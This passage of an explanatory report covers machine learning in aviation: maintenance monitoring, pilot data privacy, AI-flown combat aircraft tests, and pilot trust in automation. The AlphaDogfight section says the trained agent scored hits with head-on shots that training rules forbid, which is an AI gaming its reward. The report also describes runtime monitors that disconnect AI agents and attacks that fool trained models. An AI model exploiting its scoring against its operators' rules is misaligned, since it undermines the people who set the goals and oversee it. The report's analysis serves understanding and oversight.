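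The team had also trained 6,000 models and compared their rankings on the training data with their rankings on a separate preliminary set. The rankings changed slightly more than random shuffling would predict, which suggests that the models had learned quirks of the training data. In response, the team added more faulty gearboxes to the collection, which is possible only when more are available.

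### From advice to replacing an inspection

Most of the potential savings would come from doing fewer routine inspections. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) reports that maintenance accounts for up to 20% of an airline's direct operating costs and that the vast majority of inspections reveal no defect. Inspections are meant to find the rare defect that matters, so the fact that most find nothing doesn't make them unnecessary.

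Inspection credit is permission to replace some required inspections with monitoring, or to inspect less often. A model that improves safety as an extra check can reduce it when used in place of an inspection. Suppose an inspection finds 90% of cracks and monitoring finds 80%. If their misses are unrelated, using both leaves only 2% of cracks undetected. Replacing the inspection with monitoring leaves 20% undetected, twice as many as the inspection alone.

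Another good argument for credit is that monitoring can happen after every flight. A crack that grows to failure within 260 hours can start and cause a failure between two inspections 500 hours apart. If it starts at a random time, even perfect inspections would catch it only about half the time. A monitoring system that is less likely than an inspection to detect the crack on any one flight could still catch more of these cracks overall, if they affect something the system measures.

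Regulators have published guidance on developing such systems for helicopters, but Meissner and colleagues found no equivalent for large aeroplanes. Airlines mostly use monitoring for less critical tasks or to avoid unexpected breakdowns. The International Air Transport Association wants airlines to be able to opt out, so manufacturers would still have to provide a conventional inspection schedule as a fallback.

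Extending a maintenance interval is a more modest step. An Army official told Military Times in 2023 that historical data had let the service extend one interval on its CH-47 helicopters to 620 flight hours (*US Army turns to predictive maintenance to cut mishaps*). Mechanics still do the work, so they can find a problem the data missed, though they may find it later.

When machine learning is meant to replace an existing practice entirely, Wade and Wilson propose choosing a single model before anyone opens the final test data. If a team tried hundreds of models on the same eight faulty gearboxes, one might pass by luck.

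Under an EASA principle, a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently check its output. The principle also helps separate tools that advise people from tools that replace them. Without such a check on the output, the level of qualification should match the risk.

In the table of 10,000 flights, engineers can inspect the aircraft behind all 109 alerts. But "no alert" is also an output, so full verification means checking the other 9,891 flights too, one of which has a fault the model missed. Routine inspections provide an independent check of those flights if they continue as before. An operator that cancels an inspection because the model raised no alert is relying on an unverified output, even if an engineer reviews every alert.

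### Whose flight data are they?

Gearbox vibration data contains little information about the pilot, but a recording of a landing can show the pilot's mistakes. Pilots accept flight data monitoring on the condition that airlines keep the recordings confidential and use them only for safety. De Vos reports that ECA and IFALPA object to airlines reusing the recordings for commercial purposes, performance surveillance or discipline without explicit, collective consent. The two bodies also want the people who generate the data to share in any commercial value.

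There is a safety reason to object to using recordings for discipline and surveillance. A recording can show that an approach was too fast, but often only the crew can explain why, and pilots who fear punishment are less likely to do so. Machine learning makes it more tempting to reuse recordings this way, because those collected to find unstable approaches could also train a model that ranks pilots. The claim to a share of the revenue is a matter for pay negotiations and has little to do with safety.

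Maintenance and pilot data are also hard to separate. After a hard landing, mechanics need to know how hard the aircraft hit the runway to decide whether to inspect the landing gear. An airline can give them the measurements without the pilot's name, but anyone with the date, the aircraft and the crew roster can work out who was flying.

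## What have AI-flown combat aircraft shown in flight tests?

Software flying a combat aircraft has to act within seconds, often close to another jet, and nobody can check each decision first. Armed forces approve their own aircraft, so they have tried trained models in this role without waiting for civil regulators. A model beat a fighter pilot in a simulator in 2020, others have since flown real jets in mock dogfights, and in 2026 an uncrewed jet carried out orders from a fighter pilot in the air. Where the details are public, the testers usually gave the software the target's position, so the tests are better evidence that software can fly and follow orders than that it can find an enemy.

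### AlphaDogfight: five wins with perfect information

In August 2020 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had built agents, programs that choose their own actions, to fly simulated F-16 fighters in one-on-one gun fights. The agent from Heron Systems, a small American company, won the tournament. It then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, five fights to none.

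The leading teams used reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the agent receives a list of numbers describing both aircraft and outputs settings for the controls. The simulator calculates what happens next and awards points, perhaps 1 for being behind the opponent and −100 for hitting the ground. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's weights to raise the expected total:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

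Here r₀ is the number of points at this step, r₁ the number at the next, and so on. γ is slightly below 1, so later points count for less. With ten steps a second and γ at 0.99, a hit ten seconds from now counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of its full value. That is enough for the agent to learn to give up some speed in a hard turn for a better position later. Early in training the agent crashes constantly, which does no damage in a simulator.

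The agent learns whatever scores well, including tactics a human pilot would avoid. Heron's agent scored many of its hits while the two aircraft flew almost straight at each other. The contest allowed such shots, but US Air Force training rules forbid them because the aircraft might collide.

If the pilot and the agent had been equally good, the agent would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights. So the agent was probably better at this particular game, but the game favoured it. *Ready, Fire, Aim*, by Browne, Harp and two other US Air Force officers with test-pilot experience, points out that the agent had perfect information about the simulated world, including the opponent's exact position, speed and direction. The pilot had no such advantage.

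This matters for aiming a gun. The contest counted a hit when the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and within one degree of the aircraft's nose. At 3,000 feet, one degree is about 52 feet, slightly more than the length of an F-16, so a sensor that misplaced the opponent by that much would make a perfectly aimed shot miss.

### The X-62A: real jets and a safety pilot

DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, moved the agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 whose modified computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to DARPA, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, too little time for a pilot to notice and correct a mistake.

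A safety pilot aboard the X-62A could disconnect the agent at any time. Independently of the agent, a computer also compares measurements such as the load on the airframe with fixed limits. If the aircraft crosses one, the computer disconnects the agent and returns the jet to its ordinary F-16 flight controls, with the safety pilot flying. Like other runtime monitors, the computer only has to act while a pilot can still recover the aircraft, and doesn't need to evaluate the agent's tactics.

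A simplified dive shows how much margin such a limit needs. Suppose an agent is descending at 400 feet per second, the handover takes one second, and the pilot then pulls out with an upward acceleration of 3 g, or about 97 feet per second squared. The aircraft loses

400 × 1 + 400² ÷ (2 × 97) ≈ 1,225 feet

At 800 feet per second it loses about 4,100 feet. A limit set 1,500 feet above the lowest safe height would work in the first dive and fail badly in the second, so the limit has to account for speed as well as height.

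Independent limits also let engineers change the agents quickly. DARPA reported changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. That pace would be impossible under the civil process, where any change to a frozen model reopens its qualification. However, the X-62A's fallback is a pilot flying it as an F-16, which an uncrewed aircraft has to replace with more software.

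DARPA said the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the jet in May 2024 and described "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. The Air Force claimed in a press release that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the flight.

Browne and colleagues found that this claim was untrue. The agent was active only in parts of the flight and could not take off, fly to the test area, set up the fight, end it safely, return or land. The opponent also sent it an uninterrupted, high-quality feed of information, which no enemy would do. The Air Force corrected the release after the four officers asked about it. The X-62A result is still important because agents trained in simulation controlled a real fighter close to another aircraft, but it did little to test whether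 the agents could work out where the other aircraft was.

### Centaur: combat at longer range

A Swedish test in 2025 made the problem somewhat more realistic. Between 28 May and 3 June, Saab made three flights in a Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur agent, which Saab had added without rebuilding the aircraft's flight-critical code. Centaur's task was combat beyond visual range, in which a pilot tries to get into position to fire a missile and then turns away before the enemy's missile arrives. Saab says the pilot handed control to Centaur, which flew the manoeuvres and signalled when to fire. The shots were simulated, and the pilot could take back control.

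On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D. According to Saab, the testers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the aircraft, and also turned off command-and-control data. Without those data, the agent would have had to rely more on its own aircraft's sensors, which would make the flight a better test of perception than a dogfight with a shared feed. However, Saab and Helsing both have products to sell and published no record of wins and losses. The opponent was also a known type of aircraft in a planned test, which is much easier than facing many unidentified aircraft.

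### Two layers of software in an uncrewed jet

The US Air Force's first two collaborative combat aircraft are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which began flight tests in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which began them that October. Each has an autopilot that keeps it flying and separate mission software that determines where it goes and what it does there. If the mission software commands a left turn, the autopilot calculates how to move the control surfaces.

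A government standard defines how the two layers communicate. When Shield AI (2026) won a production contract for its Hivemind mission software in June, it said the standard lets the Air Force upgrade the software without redesigning the aircraft and use it on aircraft from different makers.

The worst publicly reported accident in these tests was the crash of a YFQ-42A shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, which injured nobody. General Atomics blamed the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and resumed flying after safety reviews and software changes (Ryan, *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*). The company's president said the autopilot was a newly designed, high-performance system (Aviation Week, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*). Nothing in this explanation points to a trained model, so the crash is weak evidence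 against machine learning, but it does show that an uncrewed jet can be lost before its mission software comes into use.

It is harder to say how much of the mission software is machine learning. Shield AI describes Hivemind as artificial intelligence that replaces a pilot, and in 2021 the company bought Heron Systems, the winner of AlphaDogfight. But the software could combine trained models with hand-written rules, and the Air Force gave no details of what it used in its most important control test of 2026. "AI-flown" therefore describes these jets less precisely than it does the X-62A.

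### First flights under mission software

In February 2026, General Atomics flew the YFQ-42A using mission software from Collins Aerospace while an operator on the ground sent it commands. Shield AI's Hivemind software first flew on the YFQ-44A the same month. Shield AI said the software handled mission changes in flight and some initial operational behaviours (Taylor, 2026, *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI*). The company reported completing its test points but gave no error rates.

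Shield AI (2026) also lists the US Navy's BQM-177 among the aircraft used in its earlier trials. The Navy normally uses this small jet as a target in weapons practice, so losing one to a software error would be a fairly minor setback. The company's announcement does not describe what the software did on those flights or how well it did it, so the flights add little to the public evidence.

### Missiles fired at digital targets

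The Air Force worked up to its first missile shot in stages. Crews first flew the aircraft with an inert missile under the wing to check how the added weight and drag affected its handling. They then used a simulated environment to check that the aircraft carried out an operator's weapon commands exactly. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A fired an inert AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert.

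A digital target is a sensible choice for a first shot because it lets engineers check that the missile leaves the aircraft cleanly and that information passes correctly between operator, aircraft and weapon. But there is no physical target for the aircraft to find or identify, or for the missile to hit. Anduril's description of the test as an "end-to-end" strike, reported by Stassis (2026) in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, is therefore generous.

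In DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), the Air Force says that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". General Dale White adds that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". Both can be true if a person authorises the attack and software performs the steps that follow. How much the person decides then depends on the parameters. An order to fire at one particular aircraft now leaves far less to the software than permission to fire at anything hostile in an area for the next ten minutes. The Air Force doesn't specify in the statement which kind of authorisation it means.

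The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 in November, also at a digital target (DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026)). It had gone through the same stages of carriage and data-link tests, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. The aircraft launched the missile from a bay inside the fuselage instead of from under the wing. An internal bay makes the aircraft harder for radar to detect, but the missile has to clear the bay before it flies away. The shot was useful evidence about releasing a missile this way and had little to do with tactical judgement.

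Boeing said in December 2025 that its MQ-28, a similar aircraft developed in Australia, had destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile while sharing targeting data with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft. The MQ-28 joined Valiant Shield, a US-led exercise in the Pacific, in June and July 2026. It flew alongside F-35s and other crewed aircraft, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*. Boeing said the exercise provided information on deploying and supporting the aircraft, but reported no measure of how well it fought.

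### Taking orders from an F-22

Both American CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026 but did not work with them, because the fighter pilots did not control the CCAs (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

The Air Force also took CCAs out of the usual test environment for a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Members of its Experimental Operations Unit, which works out how to use the aircraft in combat, flew several missions with simulated scenarios while the service's independent operational testers observed (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). Such an exercise can reveal practical problems that might not show up in a test with engineers on hand, such as slow preparation between flights.

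In early October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The pilot gave broad tactical orders, and the YFQ-44A's software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Broad orders are essential to this kind of teaming because a pilot who had to steer a second jet would have little attention left for their own.

The Air Force did not disclose the manoeuvres, combat tasks or software details (Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). It also released no figures for the pilot's workload or how often the aircraft misinterpreted an order. It may have good reasons for secrecy, but outsiders can conclude only that one pilot successfully directed one CCA on one occasion.

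Shield AI later said that Hivemind had carried out the F-22 pilot's orders. It also claimed that, in a separate flight, a group of CCAs had for the first time flown in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says*). That flight took place on 26 October and became public in November. The company did not give the number or type of aircraft, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relayed a Defense News report.

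Aircraft in formation need to know each other's positions, which friendly aircraft can simply transmit. Tactics against distant opponents are much harder if the opponents are real and try to hide. In *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, Stassis (2026) also attributes the tactics to Hivemind, but the public accounts don't show whether real aircraft played the enemy.

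### Waiting for Emerald Flag

The most demanding test of 2026 was due in December at Emerald Flag, an exercise that usually focuses on airborne networks and command systems. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida to practise with crewed fighters as part of a much larger force. "We have not yet done a [large-force exercise] with these [CCAs], for real," an officer in the experimental unit had said in September (UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*).

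When many aircraft fly together, messages can arrive late, pilots can give conflicting orders and radio channels can become crowded. A one-to-one test with an F-22 reveals little about these problems. No results had been published by early December, and the Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would provide only "limited details" afterwards.

| Test | Real | Simulated or supplied | Human role | Basis |
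|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | The human opponent | Both aircraft and the guns; the agent received exact data | Opponent | DARPA |
| X-62A, 2022–24 | Both jets | Gunfire; the opponent supplied its own position | Safety pilot could take over | DARPA and Air Force |
| Centaur, 2025 | Gripen E; also the opponent on the third flight | Missile shots | Pilot aboard could take over | Company claim |
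| YFQ-42A with Collins software, February 2026 | Aircraft | Not stated | Ground operator sent commands | Company claim |
| YFQ-44A with Hivemind, February 2026 | Aircraft | Not stated | Not stated | Company claim |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Aircraft and inert missile | Target | Operator decided on release | Air Force; "end-to-end" is a company claim |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Both aircraft | Combat tasks | F-22 pilot gave broad orders | Air Force; use of Hivemind is a company claim |
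| Formation flight, October 2026 | Several CCAs | Opponents not described | Not stated | Company claim |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | Aircraft and missile | Target | Operator decides on release, under programme policy | Air Force and company |

### The case that tactical autonomy is premature

Browne and colleagues published their criticism in 2025, before the missile shots and the F-22 test. They object to "tactical autonomy", meaning aircraft that can do a fighter pilot's job at the leading edge of combat, but do not oppose AI in military aircraft. One of the four co-authors, Brent Maggard, was close to the programme. He was then chief pilot for F-22 development tests in the unit that later helped with the July missile shot.

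The first problem is perception. A fighter pilot's displays may show friends as enemies, aircraft where there are none, or empty sky where there is an aircraft, and an enemy will try to make these errors worse. Experienced pilots can recognise that the picture makes no sense and look for more information. Programs that play chess or Go don't have this difficulty, because they receive the exact position of every piece. The officers argue that AlphaDogfight and the X-62A flights avoided the perception problem in the same way. Sending more aircraft with more sensors doesn't necessarily help, because a person or program still has to reconcile the conflicting reports.

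The second problem is a lack of combat data. According to the article, there have been only two documented American kills of crewed fighters in recent decades, in 1999 and 2017, and much of the other data on air combat is secret, unlabelled or out of date. Simulators can generate endless fights, but only with the weapons, sensors and tactics that their designers know about. The article cites a cancer-detection model whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when it was used at another hospital, and an enemy would deliberately create a much larger change in conditions.

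They also argue that trained models are easy to deceive. In one study, tiny changes to radar images caused target-recognition systems to misclassify military vehicles up to 64% of the time, and the attackers did not need to know how the systems worked. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance system by hiding in a cardboard box, carrying branches or turning somersaults. The three problems make each other worse, since a model with poor sensors and too little data is less likely to detect deception.

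The officers overstate the difficulty when they call these problems closer to insurmountable barriers than technical hurdles. For instance, they say that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous cars successfully, when it was already carrying paying passengers without drivers in several American cities. This shows that perception can improve a lot within narrow limits, but it gives little reason for optimism about air combat, because Waymo's cars drove in carefully mapped areas and faced no enemy.

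They also wrongly say that amateur players beat KataGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, in more than 97% of games. A program that researchers had trained specifically to exploit KataGo achieved that figure, and people then learned to copy its method. An enemy might find it harder to train against a CCA's secret software, but the example is still worrying because KataGo's weakness had survived millions of practice games.

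### What the programme can say in reply

The Air Force's best answer is that a CCA doesn't have to do a fighter pilot's whole job. It could carry extra missiles, fly ahead with a sensor or act as a decoy while a pilot decides what to attack. If the F-22 finds and identifies the target, the CCA has much less to perceive itself. The October test supports this limited role more than any earlier test did, because the software carried out orders from a pilot who was also flying.

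Browne and colleagues respond that close control gives up most of what autonomy was meant to provide. In 2023 Air Force leaders wanted CCAs that could fight without a link to a person, but by late 2024 they wanted tight control through line-of-sight communications. Kendall said a CCA that lost contact would return to base by default. Returning to base is a reasonable safe response, and much better than letting the aircraft choose its own targets, but it means an enemy could remove a CCA from the fight by jamming its link.

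Because the CCAs depend on a commander, the commander also becomes a more valuable target. Suppose four F-22s each direct two CCAs. If the enemy shoots down one F-22 and its CCAs go home, the force loses the use of three of its twelve aircraft. If another F-22 can take over the two CCAs, the force loses only one aircraft, but its pilot then has four CCAs to direct. The public accounts of the 2026 tests do not describe such a handover or a jammed link. They also leave open how many CCAs a pilot can manage, which will strongly affect whether pilots trust them and use them well.

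The programme's other response is staged testing, which works well for problems engineers know how to reproduce. They found the YFQ-42A's autopilot fault in a test with nobody aboard, corrected it and flew again. The missile programme also checked the handling and the data link before moving from carrying missiles to releasing them. But passing every stage is little evidence that an aircraft can perceive real targets if all the stages use digital ones.

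The tests are producing data, though mostly about the Air Force's own aircraft. Shield AI expects that the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. In a long war, this could help CCAs adapt to a new enemy tactic faster than a traditional programme would allow, but it wouldn't help on the first day, when the tactic is a surprise. Frequent updates also make earlier tests less useful.

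The public tests have done least to address the objection that an enemy would try to deceive the software. A convincing trial would need opponents who transmit nothing helpful, try to fool the sensors and fly among friendly aircraft that the software must not mistake for enemies. The Air Force may have done some of this in secret.

Browne and colleagues wanted highly autonomous aircraft to stay in research and testing until they had proved themselves in realistic combat scenarios. They wanted the Air Force to buy only as many early CCAs as it needed for experiments. The Air Force instead awarded production contracts in June 2026, a month before the first missile shot and about four months before the F-22 test. It wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and 500 ready for combat by 2032.

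Buying the aircraft early makes sense if they are useful under close human control, because better software can be added later, but it is much riskier if their value depends on that software. A defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would cut nearly $137 million from the programme's research and development, which is an odd choice when most of the open questions are about what the software can do.

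## When do pilots trust an AI partner, and when should they?

Fighter pilots need to check some of what a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) does to catch its mistakes, but checking everything would leave them little attention for anything else. Experiments provide some evidence of how pilots decide when to check, though most took place in simulators and had fewer than 30 participants. The best evidence from actual service is about a conventional system, much simpler than a CCA, that takes control of an F-16 for a few seconds when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

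### What trust rests on

Most research on trust in automation builds on a 2004 account by John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They argue that people base their trust in automation on its performance (what it does and how reliably), its process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it).

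A pilot who has flown 20 missions with a CCA that always kept formation well has evidence of its performance. If the pilot also knows that the CCA finds other aircraft with an infrared camera, this knowledge of its process is a reason to expect trouble in cloud, even if it has never failed there. And if its designers built it to carry missiles, a good record at that job is little reason to send it ahead as a scout. Pilots have less information about a trained model because nobody can fully explain its process. They have to depend more on its past performance, and a new aircraft has a short record.

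Trust also changes over time. Wang (2025) applied three models of trust, including Lee and See's, to more than 200 hours of test flights by an optionally piloted aircraft between 2021 and 2023. The analysis covers normal autonomous flight, so it is more useful for understanding how trust grows than how it recovers after a serious failure.

Pilots may rely on a system they don't much trust, or check one they do trust, so researchers also record reliance directly. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes a task in which software classifies satellite data as showing troops or not, and participants can either review the evidence or accept the answer. How often they accept the answer without reviewing the evidence is a measure of reliance that doesn't depend on what they report in a questionnaire.

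### What selective reliance is worth

Suppose a pilot working alone identifies other aircraft correctly 85% of the time. An aid is right 95% of the time in clear air but only 70% in haze, and haze is present in 20% of cases.

| How the pilot uses the aid | Right in clear air | Right in haze | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never relies on it | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Always relies on it | 95% | 70% | 90% |
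| Relies on it only in clear air | 95% | 85% | 93% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85%. The aid is better than the pilot on average, so a pilot who knew only the average would have good reason to always rely on it. Knowing about the haze cuts the errors from 10 in 100 to 7.

But doubting the aid at the wrong time also has a cost. Suppose a pilot ignores it in haze, as they should, but also ignores it on a share f of the occasions in clear air. Each of these lowers the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points, so

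overall accuracy = 93% − 8% × f

If f is three eighths, accuracy is back to 90%, and a pilot more suspicious than that would do better to follow the aid every time. The best policy also depends on how often there is haze. If haze were present on more than 40% of occasions, always relying on the aid would be worse than never using it.

These sums assume that the pilot has time to make an independent judgement and that all errors are equally bad, but neither assumption is safe in combat.

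### One faulty drone among four

A pilot directing several CCAs has to judge how far to trust each one. In 2009 Keller and Rice found that when one part of a system makes errors, people also lose trust in the reliable parts. Researchers call this the contagion or pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues tested whether it occurs in fighter pilots. Mator and Piper described the study's design in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* while the team was still collecting data.

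Each pilot monitored four drones from a cockpit simulator through six scenarios. In four of the scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. The pilot had 20 seconds to report the error before an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to attack an important ground target, then rated trust and mental workload on seven-point scales. Some scenarios mixed two types of drone, "Snake" and "Lion", to see whether this helped pilots think of the faulty drone separately from the others.

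Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes a study of thirteen experienced pilots, some retired and some still flying. One faulty drone did not significantly lower their trust in the other three. The pilots found the faulty drone more demanding to work with, and they generally reported less workload with drones they trusted more. Mixing the types of drone made no significant difference.

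This is encouraging, but a study of 13 pilots could easily miss a moderate effect. By a standard rule of thumb, a comparison this size has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in trust only if the average drop is at least 0.8 times its standard deviation across pilots. The choice of drone for the attack is also a coarse measure, because a pilot choosing at random would avoid the faulty one three times out of four. The drone's error was also mild, since lagging behind is much less alarming than picking the wrong target. Lyons told Dolan that the findings need repeating with other people and in other settings.

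Mator and Piper say people should ideally judge each machine by its own reliability. That is right if the faults are unrelated. If one of four drones lags because its engine is damaged, the pilot has no reason to doubt the others. But if it mistakes a decoy for a target, and all four run the same frozen model, the others would probably make the same mistake, so the pilot should trust all of them less. Pilots therefore need to know what caused an error, which they often can't tell by watching the formation.

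### Misleading advice about targets

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested how wrong advice affects trust. Both work for CAE USA, the training company that funded the study. Fourteen military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet in the cockpit. They had to destroy enemy air-defence radars and ignore decoys.

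Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, with five possible targets in each. The tablet combined the CCAs' sensor readings into a confidence score for each target, and a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. The experimenters controlled whether the scores were right. Participants could check a score against the readings from individual CCAs, and after each decision they saw a message showing whether they had been correct. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission, and the rating box blinked if 45 seconds passed without an entry. In two of the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to avoid them, which was intended to add to their workload.

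The paper describes four missions: one with good advice throughout, one with good advice for only the first three targets, one with bad advice throughout, and one with bad advice for only the first three targets. Average trust was 3.82 in the two missions that began with good advice and 2.37 in the two that began with bad advice. Participants also followed more of the recommendations and identified more targets correctly when the mission began with good advice.

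The paper's table of conditions contradicts this description, listing one of the well-trusted missions as having bad advice throughout. The table is probably wrong, because the description fits the results much better, but Scielzo and Lin should correct whichever is wrong before anyone relies on the figures.

If the description is right, the advice was correct 80% of the time in the first pair of missions and 20% of the time in the second. The experiment therefore shows that people lose trust in an aid that is usually wrong if they are told immediately that it is wrong. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 70% would be much harder to notice, and in combat a pilot may never learn whether a target was real.

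Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions anchor trust, because a change partway through a mission did not significantly alter trust. But this conclusion rests on whole-mission averages, which are weak evidence because three of the five recommendations in each mixed mission came before the change. A proper test would compare only the ratings given after the change.

The link between trust and performance is also weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Participants' trust ratings during the missions had no significant relationship with performance. Their trust scores on a questionnaire after each mission did correlate with correct identification (0.41) and with following the advice (0.48). But good advice would raise both trust and performance, so these correlations don't show that anyone performed better because they trusted the system more.

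The pilots scored higher than the novices on a general questionnaire about trusting technology (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), which goes against the idea that pilots are especially reluctant to trust it. The pilots were about 17 years older on average, so the difference may have little to do with flying.

### Pilots as parents

Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates for *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*. The pilots saw themselves as something like parents, who would feel responsible for the behaviour of a machine that was still developing. Such a machine might not lose their trust if it acted unethically, but one they considered mature probably would. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision and to know that it was improving, but they worried that they would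 not be able to understand the decision.

The comparison with a child could mislead pilots, because a child may learn from being corrected, but a frozen model will repeat a mistake in the same situation until engineers change it. A message that the machine "plans to improve" would therefore mean little unless a new version had passed its tests. The interviews show what pilots expect, but they took place before the first CCA had flown, and pilots may react differently to a real aircraft that has just done something wrong.

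### Reading trust from eyes and heartbeats

Asking pilots for a rating every 45 seconds is impractical in a real fight, so researchers have tried to infer trust from behaviour and physiology. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which put trained models in the X-62A, tracked pilots' eye movements and their interactions with the AI's display. A pilot who trusts the software should look at it less and spend more time on other tasks. But an overloaded pilot may also look away, so gaze alone can't show whether a pilot trusts the software or is too busy to check it.

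In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, a study partly funded by DARPA, Smith and Schnell (2026) had pilots carry out combat tasks during live air-combat manoeuvres while an autonomous agent appeared to be flying. They recorded the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, trust and performance, with and without a system designed to help pilots divide their attention between monitoring the agent and their other work. With the system on, performance and trust rose and workload fell. Higher trust is an improvement only if pilots still notice when the agent goes wrong, so the decisive test of such a system must use agents that sometimes fail.

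Scielzo and Lin also tried a wrist sensor, but lost much of the data through their own mistakes and because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the signal. That left the pilots' heart rates, which fluctuated differently around the messages telling them whether they had been right. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.07 standard deviations, and is no use for judging whether a particular pilot trusts a system at a given moment.

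Software trained on people's own ratings of their trust can at best predict what they would say about it, which may differ from how they act. An earlier model that Scielzo and Lin describe was trained this way to classify trust from people's gaze.

### A system that pilots came to trust

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. Engineers gave the F-16 six warning systems, but the accident rate did not fall. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, and the F-16's warnings often came so early that pilots ignored them or switched them off.

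The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is conventional automation that can take control from the pilot. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, predicts the path of a hard pull-up from the current position and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the path is about to meet the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

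Development of automatic ground collision avoidance began in 1984, and one of the hardest requirements was to avoid interfering with the pilot. In flight tests in 1997, pilots dived towards terrain and pulled up when they felt they had to. They then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in every test condition, pilots did not see an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground.

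A warning at a fixed height can't satisfy that rule because, as with the X-62A's height limit, the height needed depends on speed. In a 5 g pull-up, an aircraft descending at 400 feet per second loses about 620 feet, and one descending at 800 feet per second loses about 2,480. A warning at 2,500 feet would be barely in time for the faster dive and 4.7 seconds too early for the slower one.

The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off if it gets in their way, and it can't prevent collisions when it is off.

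Pilots met the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) with "fierce resistance", according to ASASI's 2021 slides, *Distrust of Automation*. Some budget holders believed that good pilots don't crash. Koltai, Ho and colleagues explain in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that supporters responded by presenting the system as an aid to combat as well as safety. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and a later Pentagon study found that fighters could not meet the target without Auto-GCAS. Edwards Air Force Base reported that engineers meanwhile kept adjusting the system's predictions, height margins and displays to reduce unwanted activations.

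The Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in September 2014. That November it pulled one out of a steep strafing attack. When a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight, the system rolled the jet upright and recovered it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Mark Skoog, who worked on the system at NASA, saw "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks of its introduction, according to AOPA.

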